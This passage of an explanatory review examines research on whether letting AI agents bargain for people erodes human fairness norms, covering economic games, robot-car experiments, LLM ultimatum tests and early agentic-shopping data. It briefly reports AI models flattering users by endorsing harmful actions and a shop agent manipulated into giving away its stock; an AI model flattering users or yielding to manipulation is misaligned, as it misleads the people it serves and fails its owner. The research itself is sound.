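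The penalty may have disappeared because anyone who contributed less to spite the AI would also have hurt two people. In delegated trade, a buyer usually deals with one seller at a time and can offer that seller less. Players also contributed similar amounts whether the AI always gave everything or never gave anything, so they probably could not tell what it was doing.

Yasseri and colleagues cite evidence that rewards and punishments can also reduce the bias against machines. It comes from an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), described by Mutzner and colleagues, in which participants believed that all their partners were machines. Cooperation rose when participants could punish their partners, but it stayed below the level in human groups unless they could also reward them. This is a reason to keep ratings and other sanctions that reach the owner when people trade through AI agents.

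Culture may also matter. *Philosophy*, a news item from LMU Munich, describes experiments in which Americans took advantage of cooperative machines much more often than Japanese participants did. The researchers think guilt explains the difference, because participants in Japan reported feeling it equally towards people and machines. But in Fu and colleagues' study, students in Osaka offered less to AI than to each other, so the machine penalty does exist in Japan, at least in bargaining.

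### Paying to harm people who use AI

Some people may see delegation itself as breaking a norm. Niszczota and Antoniou's British participants rated even an equal split as less appropriate when a language model had made it. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would pay to act on such disapproval.

First, workers counted emojis in five crowded pictures and earned 20 pence for each correct count. Some could press a button to see Gemini's answer, which was always correct. (Gemini is Google's language model.) Then 491 other people, a representative British sample, each had 40 pence and could spend any of it to destroy the bonus of a worker who had earned the full £1. Each penny spent destroyed 5 pence of the bonus, and nobody gained anything from it.

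On average, participants destroyed about 10 per cent of the bonus of workers who had no access to the AI, so some people will destroy a stranger's money for no obvious reason. Workers who had used the AI once lost 14 per cent, those who had used it three times lost 25 per cent, and those who had used it for all five pictures lost 36 per cent. The 26-point difference between the heaviest users and workers without access looks like a response to using the AI. Half of the participants destroyed no more than 20 per cent of the heaviest users' bonuses, so a harsher minority pulled up the average.

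Punishing workers for using AI resembles third-party punishment, since the punishers lost nothing when the workers got help. The more workers used the AI, the lazier and less competent participants tended to rate them. Punishers seem to have been enforcing a norm that people should earn their rewards through their own effort.

It is less clear that anyone would punish Celine for letting software sell her bike, because her money comes mainly from giving up the bike, whereas the bonus in the counting task was supposed to be earned through effort. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' games rated delegating decisions as appropriate on the whole, and they did not clearly treat people worse for choosing to delegate. The evidence that people punish delegation is therefore stronger for paid work than for bargaining. The counting experiment may also have drawn unusual attention to AI use, because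 each participant judged 13 cases in a row, although the results were much the same in the first set of cases each person saw.

Punishment rose less steeply with the worker's use of language models when the person punishing often used them too. If using AI makes people more tolerant of it, this sanction will weaken as AI spreads. But people who disapprove of AI may use it less, and an experiment at a single point in time cannot distinguish these two explanations.

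### Whether to tell the other side

An owner can try to avoid these penalties by not mentioning the agent. In another version of Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players could secretly delegate to ChatGPT, and their partners made a single decision without knowing whether the player or ChatGPT was deciding. Partners did not penalize these players and treated them as well as people they knew were deciding for themselves.

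When delegation was secret, most players thought that others would probably delegate, and players did delegate 41 per cent of decisions, compared with 38 per cent when delegation was open. Partners still gave everyone the benefit of the doubt, so they often treated people who had delegated to ChatGPT better than they would have had they known. Secrecy preserved cooperation by leaving people mistaken, or at least unsure, about whom they were dealing with.

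This gives owners a financial reason to hide their agents, even if the agents behave the same either way. Suppose an agent receives 6 units in the trust game whenever the sender trusts it, and always returns half. At the rates of trust in the experiment, its owner would average about 2.2 units if senders thought they were dealing with the owner, and about 1.9 if they knew about the agent.

People may find it hard to hide their use of AI in exchanges that involve a lot of writing, such as bargaining. When judges saw only the choices, they could barely tell ChatGPT from a person. They were right 56 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and did no better than chance in the other games. When they also saw a short written reason for each choice, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, because ChatGPT's explanations were more technical. Newer models may be better at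 sounding like the people they represent.

Participants in the secret version also never found out who had made the decisions. The experiment therefore measured the benefits of secrecy but not the harm that could follow if people discovered it. If many people learned afterwards that they had been writing to an AI agent, they might become warier of every stranger who messages them, including those who bargain for themselves.

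Niszczota and Grützner found slight evidence of such suspicion. Some workers had to report their own AI use, while the experimenters recorded it for others. Workers who reported using no AI lost 11.5 per cent of their bonus, compared with 9.7 per cent for those recorded as using none. The difference is small but statistically significant in the main analysis, and it suggests that when people can delegate in secret, those who don't may have trouble proving it. Workers who reported using the AI for every picture lost 32 per cent, slightly less than the 36 per cent lost by those recorded as doing so.

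Disclosure also has a benefit that these experiments did not measure. In the earlier illustrative model, it protected people who bargained for themselves, because proposers could make low offers only to the delegates that accepted anything. If real markets work like this, disclosure would reduce goodwill toward owners, while secrecy would keep cooperation high at first but make it harder for people to keep offers fair by refusing low ones.

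Dvorak and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires openness about AI-generated content, and argue that such rules need to come with measures that give people reason to trust the AI, such as rigorous independent testing. The results with fair agents show that people can cooperate fully with an agent they know is a machine. It might also help to tell a buyer more than that an AI is involved, such as whose agent it is, who gets the money and what the owner told it to do. In the experiments by Dvorak, Godazgar and Fu and their colleagues, participants knew almost nothing about the person behind the AI, and the measured penalty may be largest when people know so little about the owner.

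## Experiments on carry-over to later human dealings

People who offer an AI agent's owner a slightly worse deal may still treat each other as well as before once no agent is involved. The practice hypothesis predicts instead that people who have let machines deal for them will be less fair, or less ready to resist unfairness, when they next deal with one another.

Nobody seems to have tested carry-over by letting people delegate their bargaining to AI agents for a while and then taking the agents away. The closest experiment used toy-sized cars. In several others, people dealt with an AI or a simple program and then with a person.

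### Giving way on a narrow road

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports an experiment in which 300 people in the United States drove small robot cars over the internet, watching the road through a camera on the car. Players were paired, and their cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. Each pair played ten rounds. Players could earn up to $1.50 a round, but they earned less for every second they took to reach the far end, and nothing if they crashed or took more than 30 seconds. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 per cent, so giving way reduced a player's bonus.

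Game theorists call this the *chicken game*. Suppose a clear run is worth 10 and swerving costs 4 (these numbers are illustrative). A player then earns the following:

| | Other player goes straight | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Player goes straight | 0 | 10 |
| Player swerves | 6 | 6 |

Each player wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, both get nothing. Two players who always swerve earn 6 each per round. If they take turns swerving, each earns 10 in one round and 6 in the next, an average of 8. But one player has to swerve first, without knowing whether the other will swerve in the next round.

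Some of the cars had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. Players who both go straight then lose a little time instead of crashing. If the automatic swerve costs each of them 3, they earn 7, and going straight becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. Shirado and colleagues say that this turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma, since both players would earn more by taking turns (8 against 7). That is true only if the automatic swerve costs more than half as much as a manual one. If it costs 1, two players who go straight earn 9 each, which is more than they would earn by taking turns.

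Other cars had automatic braking, which stopped the car once at a set distance and left the driver to decide what to do next. Another group had both systems, with the automatic swerve set to cost more than a manual one. Half of the pairs could also send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players were taking turns to give way. Each figure comes from 15 pairs.

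| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking did not disrupt turn-taking. Among pairs who could not send messages, it also raised the share of rounds in which one player gave way to the other, from 34.6 per cent without assistance to 48.6 per cent. With automatic steering, the share was only 4.7 per cent, because most players kept going and let the machine swerve.

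Among pairs who could send messages, players with automatic steering earned an average of 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for unassisted drivers. They even earned more than the unassisted drivers who took turns. Taking turns is mainly a way to avoid crashes without losing too much time, and players with automatic steering no longer needed it. Changed incentives alone could therefore explain why turn-taking disappeared while the steering was on.

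Shirado and colleagues call the gap in earnings a 14.7 per cent "surcharge" that unassisted drivers paid for the opportunity to take turns. But players did not choose which car to drive, so the figure does not show that anyone thought the opportunity was worth the money. The survey afterwards is better evidence that people valued courtesy, because players were more satisfied with partners who gave way, regardless of their own earnings.

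The group with both systems gives more reason to think that money was not the whole explanation. These players would have earned most by taking turns, but those who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 per cent of rounds. They also used messages only 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for unassisted drivers. Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic steering stopped people from seeing the road as a shared problem. But the stakes also differed, since unassisted drivers who failed to coordinate could lose the whole bonus, while players with both systems would usually lose only time.

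### Switching the steering off

If automatic steering changes only incentives, people should start giving way again soon after it stops. Shirado and colleagues tested this with 60 of their 300 participants, all of whom could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove unassisted for five rounds and then with automatic steering for five, while the other 15 pairs did the reverse. The researchers told everyone about the change when it happened.

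Players who gained automatic steering quickly stopped giving way, but those who lost it did not give way significantly more often afterward (P = 0.826). They kept driving and messaging much as before, even though they could now crash head-on. The paper concludes that the social effects of the assistance persist after it ends, and that recovery may take time and effort.

The result is suggestive but a weak basis for such a broad conclusion. Five rounds amount to at most two and a half minutes of driving. With only 15 pairs, the test could easily have missed a partial recovery. The players also kept the same partner, so they may simply have stuck to a pattern their pair had settled into. They might have behaved quite differently towards somebody new.

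The pairs who lost automatic steering had never taken turns with each other, so they had no shared habit to recover. The experiment therefore tested whether a habit would form late, but the practice hypothesis is mainly about whether an existing habit fades. Testing for fading would require some pairs to drive unassisted, then with automatic steering, then unassisted again, preferably with a new partner at the end. The existing result may be more relevant to people who grow up with AI agents than to adults who start using them after years of bargaining for themselves.

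In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) repeated the game with 240 people, half of whom drove virtual cars instead of physical ones. Among pairs without automatic steering, the setting made a large difference:

| | Virtual cars | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking without messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

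Messages helped much more when people knew that the cars were real. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in any of the four settings, across 600 rounds, so the immediate effect of the steering is unlikely to be a fluke. But the follow-up never switched the steering off, so the only evidence that the effect lasts after the steering is switched off comes from the original 15 pairs.

An AI agent that asks its owner to decide before closing a deal is like automatic braking, while one that settles the price itself is like automatic steering. If the comparison holds, a rule like eBay's, which requires a person to review each order, might preserve more reciprocity than its critics would expect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an owner who approves a deal on a phone may see only a price, whereas a driver who brakes is still looking at the other car.

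### After unfair treatment by an AI

In the driving experiments, the machine took over part of what people did. Other researchers have studied how being subject to a machine's decision affects what people do next. This work is more relevant to people who still bargain for themselves with other people's agents than to people who delegate.

In *AI-induced indifference*, Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 2,425 people. Either a person or an AI first gave each participant an unfair share of money or work. In a second game, participants could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who had behaved unfairly.

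This is what the paper means by acting prosocially, which readers might otherwise take to mean being generous. In the first experiment, the prosocial choice was purely a punishment. In the others, there was also a player who had behaved fairly, and the same choice rewarded that player. The percentages who made the prosocial choice were as follows:

| Experiment | After an unfair AI | After an unfair person |
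|---|---|---|
| 1 (499 people) | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (401 people, a year before ChatGPT's release) | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b (521 people, a year after its release) | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 (1,004 people) | 64.0% | 77.4% |

The much higher percentages from experiment 2a onwards probably reflect the chance to reward someone who deserved it. In the third experiment, the initial unfairness concerned time rather than money, and the choices in the second game had real consequences. The gap remained, so it does not seem to depend on the two situations being alike.

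Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to blame. People blamed the AI less than they blamed a person for the same unfair division. Because they blamed it less, they felt less desire to see injustice punished, and this carried over to a human wrongdoer who had no part in the first game. The gap was similar before and after ChatGPT made AI familiar, which is some evidence that it will not disappear as people get used to the technology.

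The comparison does not establish that the AI made people care less than they normally would, although the word "indifference" suggests it did. Every participant had been treated unfairly by either a person or an AI. The unfair person may have made participants angry and readier to punish than usual, while the unfair AI may have left them about where they started. Separating these explanations would require a group whose first game was fair or who played no first game.

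The finding could still matter in a market under either explanation. People stay fair partly because victims of unfairness get angry and punish the next offender. If agents made most of the unfair offers and people didn't resent them, there would be less of that anger. The finding also concerns willingness to punish, which is where the models of decay begin. But it cannot apply to someone whose own agent handles everything, because that person never sees the unfair offers.

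The AI in these experiments also did not represent anyone. A buyer who blames a greedy owner for an agent's stingy offer may stay as angry as ever.

### A new partner after a bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, point out that Zhang and colleagues included no AI that behaved neutrally or well, so any AI might have had the same effect regardless of its behavior. Harrell and Traeger tested this in two prisoner's dilemma studies with a total of 4,171 Americans.

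Participants first played ten rounds with a partner whom the researchers described as either a bot or a person. The partner was always a simple program, so its behaviour did not depend on the label. The program followed one of four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, choosing at random, or playing *tit for tat*, which meant cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a real person they had not met before.

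People who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the new partner than people who thought they had played a person. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first study and 0.74 times as high in the second. If half of those who thought they had played a person cooperated in a given round, roughly 32 per cent of those who thought they had played a bot would do so in the first study and 43 per cent in the second.

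The smaller estimate is more trustworthy. In the first study, the researchers paired people who had played the same first game, so two people who had both faced a hostile bot could provoke each other. Those who had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their new partner was not real. In the second study, partners came from any of the groups, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

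The program's strategy also carried over, by about as much whether people thought it was a bot or a person. Compared with people whose first partner had played at random, those whose first partner had played tit for tat had about three times the odds of cooperating with the new partner in the first study, and about twice the odds in the second. The effect of the strategy can offset the effect of believing the partner was a bot. Based on the estimates from either study, people who had played a tit-for-tat bot would start out with 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of cooperating, compared with people who had played a random program they thought was a person. Dealing with a reliable bot may therefore prepare people better for dealing with other people than dealing with an unreliable person does.

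In the second study, Harrell and Traeger measured empathy before the first game began. People who expected to play a bot felt less empathy towards their partner, and this statistically accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation. They may still have felt less empathy when they started the second game. Harrell and Traeger also suggest that a person may seem less predictable after a bot, which would make cooperating feel riskier.

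In the second study, the benefit of playing with a tit-for-tat partner disappeared by the fifth round with the new partner, and the benefit of an always-cooperative partner by the third. The harm from a partner who always defected appeared only in the fourth round but lasted to the end. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether bad experiences outlast good ones, but the pattern gives little reason to hope that cooperative agents will teach people to cooperate.

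The bots in these studies were simple programs that could not talk, and participants were not told where a bot's earnings would go. People might feel more empathy towards an agent that could explain what its owner needed.

### Teaching an AI to be fair

Contact with AI can also make people less tolerant of unfairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 ultimatum offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from other participants. Some learned that their answers would train an AI, and a webcam icon on the screen reminded them. The researchers did not say how the AI would learn.

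In the first experiment, with 213 people, those who thought they were training an AI refused more offers of $3 or less. They expected to face the same AI in a later session with more money at stake, so they might have refused low offers to get better ones for themselves later. The second experiment, with 335 people, therefore included a group who were told that only other participants would meet the AI. This group refused unfair offers about as often as those who expected to meet it themselves. According to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, the result also held when nobody in the study would meet the trained AI.

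Refusing an unfair offer cost participants little in these experiments. The computer picked one of the 24 rounds for payment and paid 5 per cent of the amount, so refusing $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or well under a cent on average. People might be less willing to refuse unfair offers when more money is at stake, such as when buying a used car.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments and added the test most relevant to carry-over. Participants could return and repeat the task, knowing that their answers would not train an AI. Those who had earlier trained one still refused more unfair offers than those who had not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that refusing had become a habit.

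Kool is more cautious about the motive in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU news article. The researchers had not asked people why they refused offers, and he suggests that the training instructions may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair ones, without much thought for the future.

Unlike most spillovers in this field, the effect survived a break between sessions. But this carry-over is narrow, because people returned to the same game with the same sort of offers. Nobody tested whether they had become tougher when a landlord or a car dealer made them a bad offer. People may have remembered how they had played and wanted to be consistent, and those who came back may have differed from those who did not.

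The experiments support the practice hypothesis's claim that exercising a norm can strengthen it. They do not show that a norm weakens when people stop exercising it, because the comparison group answered just as many offers. The earlier experiments on habits formed under different rules have a similar gap.

The results suggest a way to keep owners in practice at judging fairness. An AI agent could occasionally show its owner a real offer, ask whether it was fair and explain that it would learn from the answer. If owners responded as Treiman and colleagues' participants did, they would refuse unfair offers more often than they would if no AI were learning from them. Some owners might instead teach the agent to accept any profitable offer, particularly if the sums were large enough to matter to them.

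### Norm leakage

These studies measure choices about money. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus more on manners. They propose that people who get used to giving curt orders to a chatbot, which never takes offence and rarely objects, may begin to speak to other people in the same way and judge them more harshly. They call this *norm leakage* and present it as a hypothesis, for which there is some evidence.

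The best evidence for carry-over is an experiment by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 people all talked to GPT-4. Some believed it was an AI and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who thought they were talking to an AI were more demanding, and afterwards they judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The difference was small, at 0.24 standard deviations. A person picked at random from the AI group would be a harsher judge than one picked from the other group about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

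Gu and colleagues also cite Kim and McGill, who found that artificial agents that displayed emotional and social abilities made real people seem less human by comparison. Participants then became more tolerant of mistreatment of those people. This suggests that making agents more lifelike could do harm as well as bring the benefits that Harrell and Traeger hope for.

On this account, flattery should make leakage worse. In research described by Gu and colleagues, 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described manipulating or harming someone. A single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and repair it. An owner who set an insulting limit might likewise never learn that it was insulting if their agent reports that the seller was unreasonable.

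The proposal makes the falsifiable prediction that people who use conversational AI more will become blunter with other people, expect less give and take, and judge others more severely. The effect should be larger among users of highly compliant systems, and perhaps among children still learning to take turns and be polite. Gu and colleagues accept that people may keep their habits with AI separate from how they treat other people, especially in close relationships, and that some may even practise patience with AI. Text messaging had already made people more abrupt, so finding that messages are ruder than they were ten years ago would be weak evidence that AI is responsible.

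Leakage and the practice hypothesis would often predict the same thing, but their predictions differ for two kinds of user. The first sets up a shopping agent and hardly speaks to it again. Because this person has stopped bargaining, the practice hypothesis predicts a loss, whereas leakage predicts almost none. The second haggles over every purchase in person but spends the working day ordering a chatbot about. Leakage predicts that this person will become more demanding, while the practice hypothesis gives no reason to expect any change. Comparing these two kinds of user would be more informative than comparing heavy and light users of AI.

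### Null results and longer studies

The published experiments lean towards finding some carry-over, though this may partly reflect what researchers choose to study and journals choose to publish. Some results point the other way. Automatic braking did not significantly change turn-taking. Treiman and colleagues' participants treated offers from an AI and from a person alike, unlike participants in several earlier studies. In public goods games run by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, labelling a group member as an AI had no measurable effect on contributions. If people behave no differently towards the AI in a group, they have less to carry over. Yasseri and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, conclude that AI does not consistently erode or strengthen cooperation.

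Few studies last more than a day. Gu and colleagues describe a four-week trial in which people who used a chatbot more also reported more emotional dependence on it and less socialising with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial had no comparison group without one, and the heavier users may have been lonelier to begin with. A two-week trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, did have a comparison group, which received information instead. Symptoms of depression fell more among the chatbot's users. Weeks of talking to software can evidently change people measurably, but neither trial, as Gu and colleagues describe them, measured fairness, punishment or bargaining.

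### From minutes in a game to years of shopping

Most of these experiments test how people behave after dealing *with* a machine, and provide less evidence about dealing *through* one. Harrell and Traeger's participants made ten decisions against a bot, and Treiman and colleagues' participants judged 24 offers, so neither group was out of practice. Only the driving experiments took away a choice people would otherwise have made, and even those drivers controlled their cars for most of each round. A shopper whose agent does everything has far less to do than these participants did, and also far less contact with anything that might affect how they later treat people.

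The effects could grow or shrink over time. Gu and colleagues expect small changes to accumulate with repetition. But laboratory experiments test people moments after they leave the machine, whereas in ordinary life someone may share a meal, argue with a colleague and let another driver into the queue between one delegated purchase and the next. If a few rounds with a real person are enough to wipe out the influence of a cooperative bot, a day among other people might wipe out much of the influence of a bad one. Routine delegation would then have to replace a good deal of human contact, not just a few hours of haggling, before it changed how people treated each other.

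A ten-round game also cannot show slower changes, such as shifts in what people expect others to refuse or what children learn from their parents.

Even a modest carry-over could matter when combined with delegation. In the earlier illustrative market, people rejected 60 per cent of low offers, and such offers became profitable once agents that accepted anything handled more than 37.5 per cent of responses. If dealing with unfair agents also lowered people's rejection rate by 13 percentage points, about the largest gap that Zhang and colleagues found, people would reject 47 per cent of low offers. That would still make low offers unprofitable in a market without agents, but they would become profitable once agents handled about 20 per cent of responses. This gives only a sense of scale, because rejecting an offer is not the same as punishing a stranger.

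## AI agents in trial and real markets

Whether AI agents help keep offers fair depends on how often they refuse low offers and how much bargaining people delegate to them. As of late 2026, people delegate very little.

### What language models offer and refuse

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six language models play the ultimatum game for imaginary sums from $10 to $10,000. Sometimes a model played for itself and sometimes it advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. The researchers ran each combination 50 times. These are the averages across all of them:

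| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook player who cares only about money and expects the same of everyone else. The two smallest models gave away more than half. The larger Llama gave away about 92 per cent of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20 per cent when it advised a person in the same position. Its average looks human only because it combines such different cases. Four of the six models offered less when advising a person than when playing for themselves, so tests in which a model plays for itself are a poor guide to how it would act as a delegate.

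The large offers may have little to do with generosity, since many of the models' explanations focus on the risk of refusal. Mistral, for example, advised one person to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to an AI, to be sure of getting something. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful has made some of them too accommodating. They also warn that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it arrived at an offer.

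As responders, four of the six models would accept less than 20 per cent on average, and GPT-5 mini would accept almost any positive amount. If each model's average were a fixed minimum, low offers would become profitable in the earlier illustrative market once GPT-5 mini handled 37.5 per cent of responses. An equal mix of all six models would have to handle about 84 per cent.

Textbook selfishness also works badly against people. If people refuse offers below 25 per cent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, someone who followed GPT-5 mini's advice when dealing with another person would lose about 92 per cent of what they could have earned. Owners of such an agent therefore have a financial reason to make it fairer, but that reason would disappear if agents that accept anything replaced the people who refuse low offers.

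Models have been much stricter in another kind of test. In *Outraged AI* (2025), several models, including GPT-3.5 and o3-mini, could pay to punish unfair divisions of 30 units. They punished more often than people did, and the cost of punishing affected them less. People punished more as the division became more unequal, but the models already punished heavily when it was 16 to 14. The wording of the tasks may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of test. Offering a model a chance to punish may suggest that it should, while asking for the lowest share it should accept may prompt the textbook answer.

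*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that language models often reject low offers unless told to act purely as rational maximisers. The exception matters because an owner who asks for "the best deal you can get" is giving nearly that instruction. The models in these experiments are all much less advanced than those that power the newest agents, so the results are better evidence that models differ than of how any current agent behaves.

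### Similar gains from different styles

A one-off offer leaves out most of what happens when people haggle. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a longer game, in which three players traded coloured chips over nine turns. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player's private values for the other colours were drawn at random between 10 cents and $1.

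Suppose two players each value a green chip at 50 cents, but the first values a blue chip at 20 cents and the second values it at 90. If the first player trades one blue chip for one green, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40. If the first player gives two blue chips for one green, the first gains only 10 cents and the second gains $1.30.

The researchers compared 216 people with language models and with a program written for the game that estimated how much other players valued their chips. In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 per cent, but they traded differently. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies usually accepted. The program written for the game asked for more than it gave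 and its offers were often refused, yet its groups did best, with 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain across the three versions of the game.

Qian and colleagues interpret the equal swaps as a fairness norm. That may be right, but swapping equal numbers of chips doesn't necessarily benefit both players equally, and players who don't know how much the other values each chip may swap one for one because it is simple. When the researchers asked people about their strategy, 112 responses mentioned maximising profit and 56 mentioned collaboration.

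The paper warns that repeated dealings with agents that bargain very hard "may undermine human fairness norms altogether". It also suggests that people may become more aggressive when they realise they are facing a soft negotiator. Both claims are conjectures, because every group in the experiment consisted entirely of people or entirely of one kind of agent, so no person bargained with an agent.

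PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) offers an anecdote about people exploiting a soft negotiator: Wall Street Journal journalists talked a shopkeeping AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Journalists with a story to write aren't typical customers, and nobody checked whether they drove harder bargains with people afterwards.

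### The same bike for $38

Celine's folding bike sold for $65 in the market that Anthropic's employees took part in. In another version of that market, her agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The deals were real in only one of the all-Opus versions, where agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

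People got worse prices when the weaker model, Haiku, represented them instead of Opus. With Opus, sellers received $2.68 more for the same item and buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

After the trading, participants saw what their agents had bought and sold in all four versions, without knowing which model had made the trades. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4.

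Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. The evidence is consistent with this but weaker than it looks. With a sample of only 28, a moderate preference for Opus could easily go undetected. And if the fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to the seller) to 7 (unfair to the buyer), a weak agent's losses on sales and purchases would cancel out in the average. Still, people could plausibly miss the difference. Someone who gets $38 for a ten-year-old bike with a bad latch may well think that is fair, unless they know that a better agent would have got $65.

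Participants had little chance to enforce fairness even if they noticed an unfair deal. Anthropic's account mentions no ratings, appeals or right to back out of a deal. As colleagues, they could at least have complained to each other when they met to swap goods, which strangers trading by post could not have done.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for tough tactics got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from setting higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for tough tactics paid no less. If people come to express fairness norms through their instructions to agents, setting a price limit may have more effect than asking the agent to be kind or ruthless. However, the sample was small, and Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that owners' prompts did affect their agents' performance.

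Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tried a similar market with books in six of the company's offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked pairs of books the same way as its owner 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers reran the trading dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did. An agent with such a weak grasp of its owner's taste in books probably knows even less about which offers the owner would consider stingy.

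*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research in which some agents in simulated markets bargained much worse than others, and some overspent.

### Advice, purchases and bargaining in late 2026

Headlines use "AI shopping" for three activities that affect norms very differently. A person who asks a chatbot which kettle to buy still decides whether the price is fair. An agent that orders the kettle may make that judgement for the buyer. Only an agent that negotiates the price takes over the buyer's bargaining.

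Visa's *2026 Global Digital Shopping Index Agentic Edition* (2026) found that 48 per cent of online shoppers had used some form of AI to research their latest purchase. The survey covered 5,241 people in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying*.

Purchases by AI agents are rare. The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026 (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*). Stripe had processed $40 billion in total payments over the same period a year earlier, so agents handled roughly five cents in every $100. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) put agents' share of orders even lower, at about one in 6,150.

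Agents' orders can grow quickly and still be a tiny share of the total. Forter, which sells fraud protection to online shops, counts orders that an agent handled from finding the product to paying for it. Its *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports 197 times as many of these orders over the holiday as in the 2025 peak season. If agents had placed one order in a million in 2025, that rise would still leave them with less than 0.02 per cent of orders. Agents' orders on Forter's network averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases, so people are not using agents only for cheap household goods.

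These counts miss some of agents' influence. In the example that opens PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (2026), an agent finds a shop for a buyer, who then completes the purchase somewhere else. The buyer uses an agent to search but still makes the final decision.

The technology is also new. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times it was three months old. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an executive at the consulting firm Accenture said that agents made less than 1 per cent of US purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday but could make 10 per cent a year later. Accenture advises retailers on this kind of change, so the forecast deserves less weight than the figure for past purchases.

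None of these figures measures bargaining. Nearly all the orders that Stripe and Forter record presumably went through at posted prices. Meta's Muse can haggle for its users, but nobody seems to have published how often it does.

Businesses have a stronger reason to let agents negotiate. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that automation lets a firm bargain with suppliers it could not afford to deal with one by one. Much of that bargaining would be new, so the firm's own buyers would lose little practice. A small supplier that had never had to negotiate with the firm might now have to negotiate with its agent.

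### What people say they would delegate

Survey results vary widely on how many people would let AI make purchasing decisions for them. Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers in January and found that at most 11 per cent would let AI make the purchase decision, even for things like household supplies. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* describes a February Ipsos survey of 1,500 American adults, in which 27 per cent of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval. ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports a poll of more than 2,000 people in which 69 per cent would let AI buy something without asking them first.

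Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the polls asked. Someone might happily let software reorder the same washing powder every month but refuse to let it choose a brand. Reordering delegates payment for a decision the person has already made, so it takes away almost no practice in judging a deal. The Black Friday figures are better evidence than any of these polls because they record what people did.

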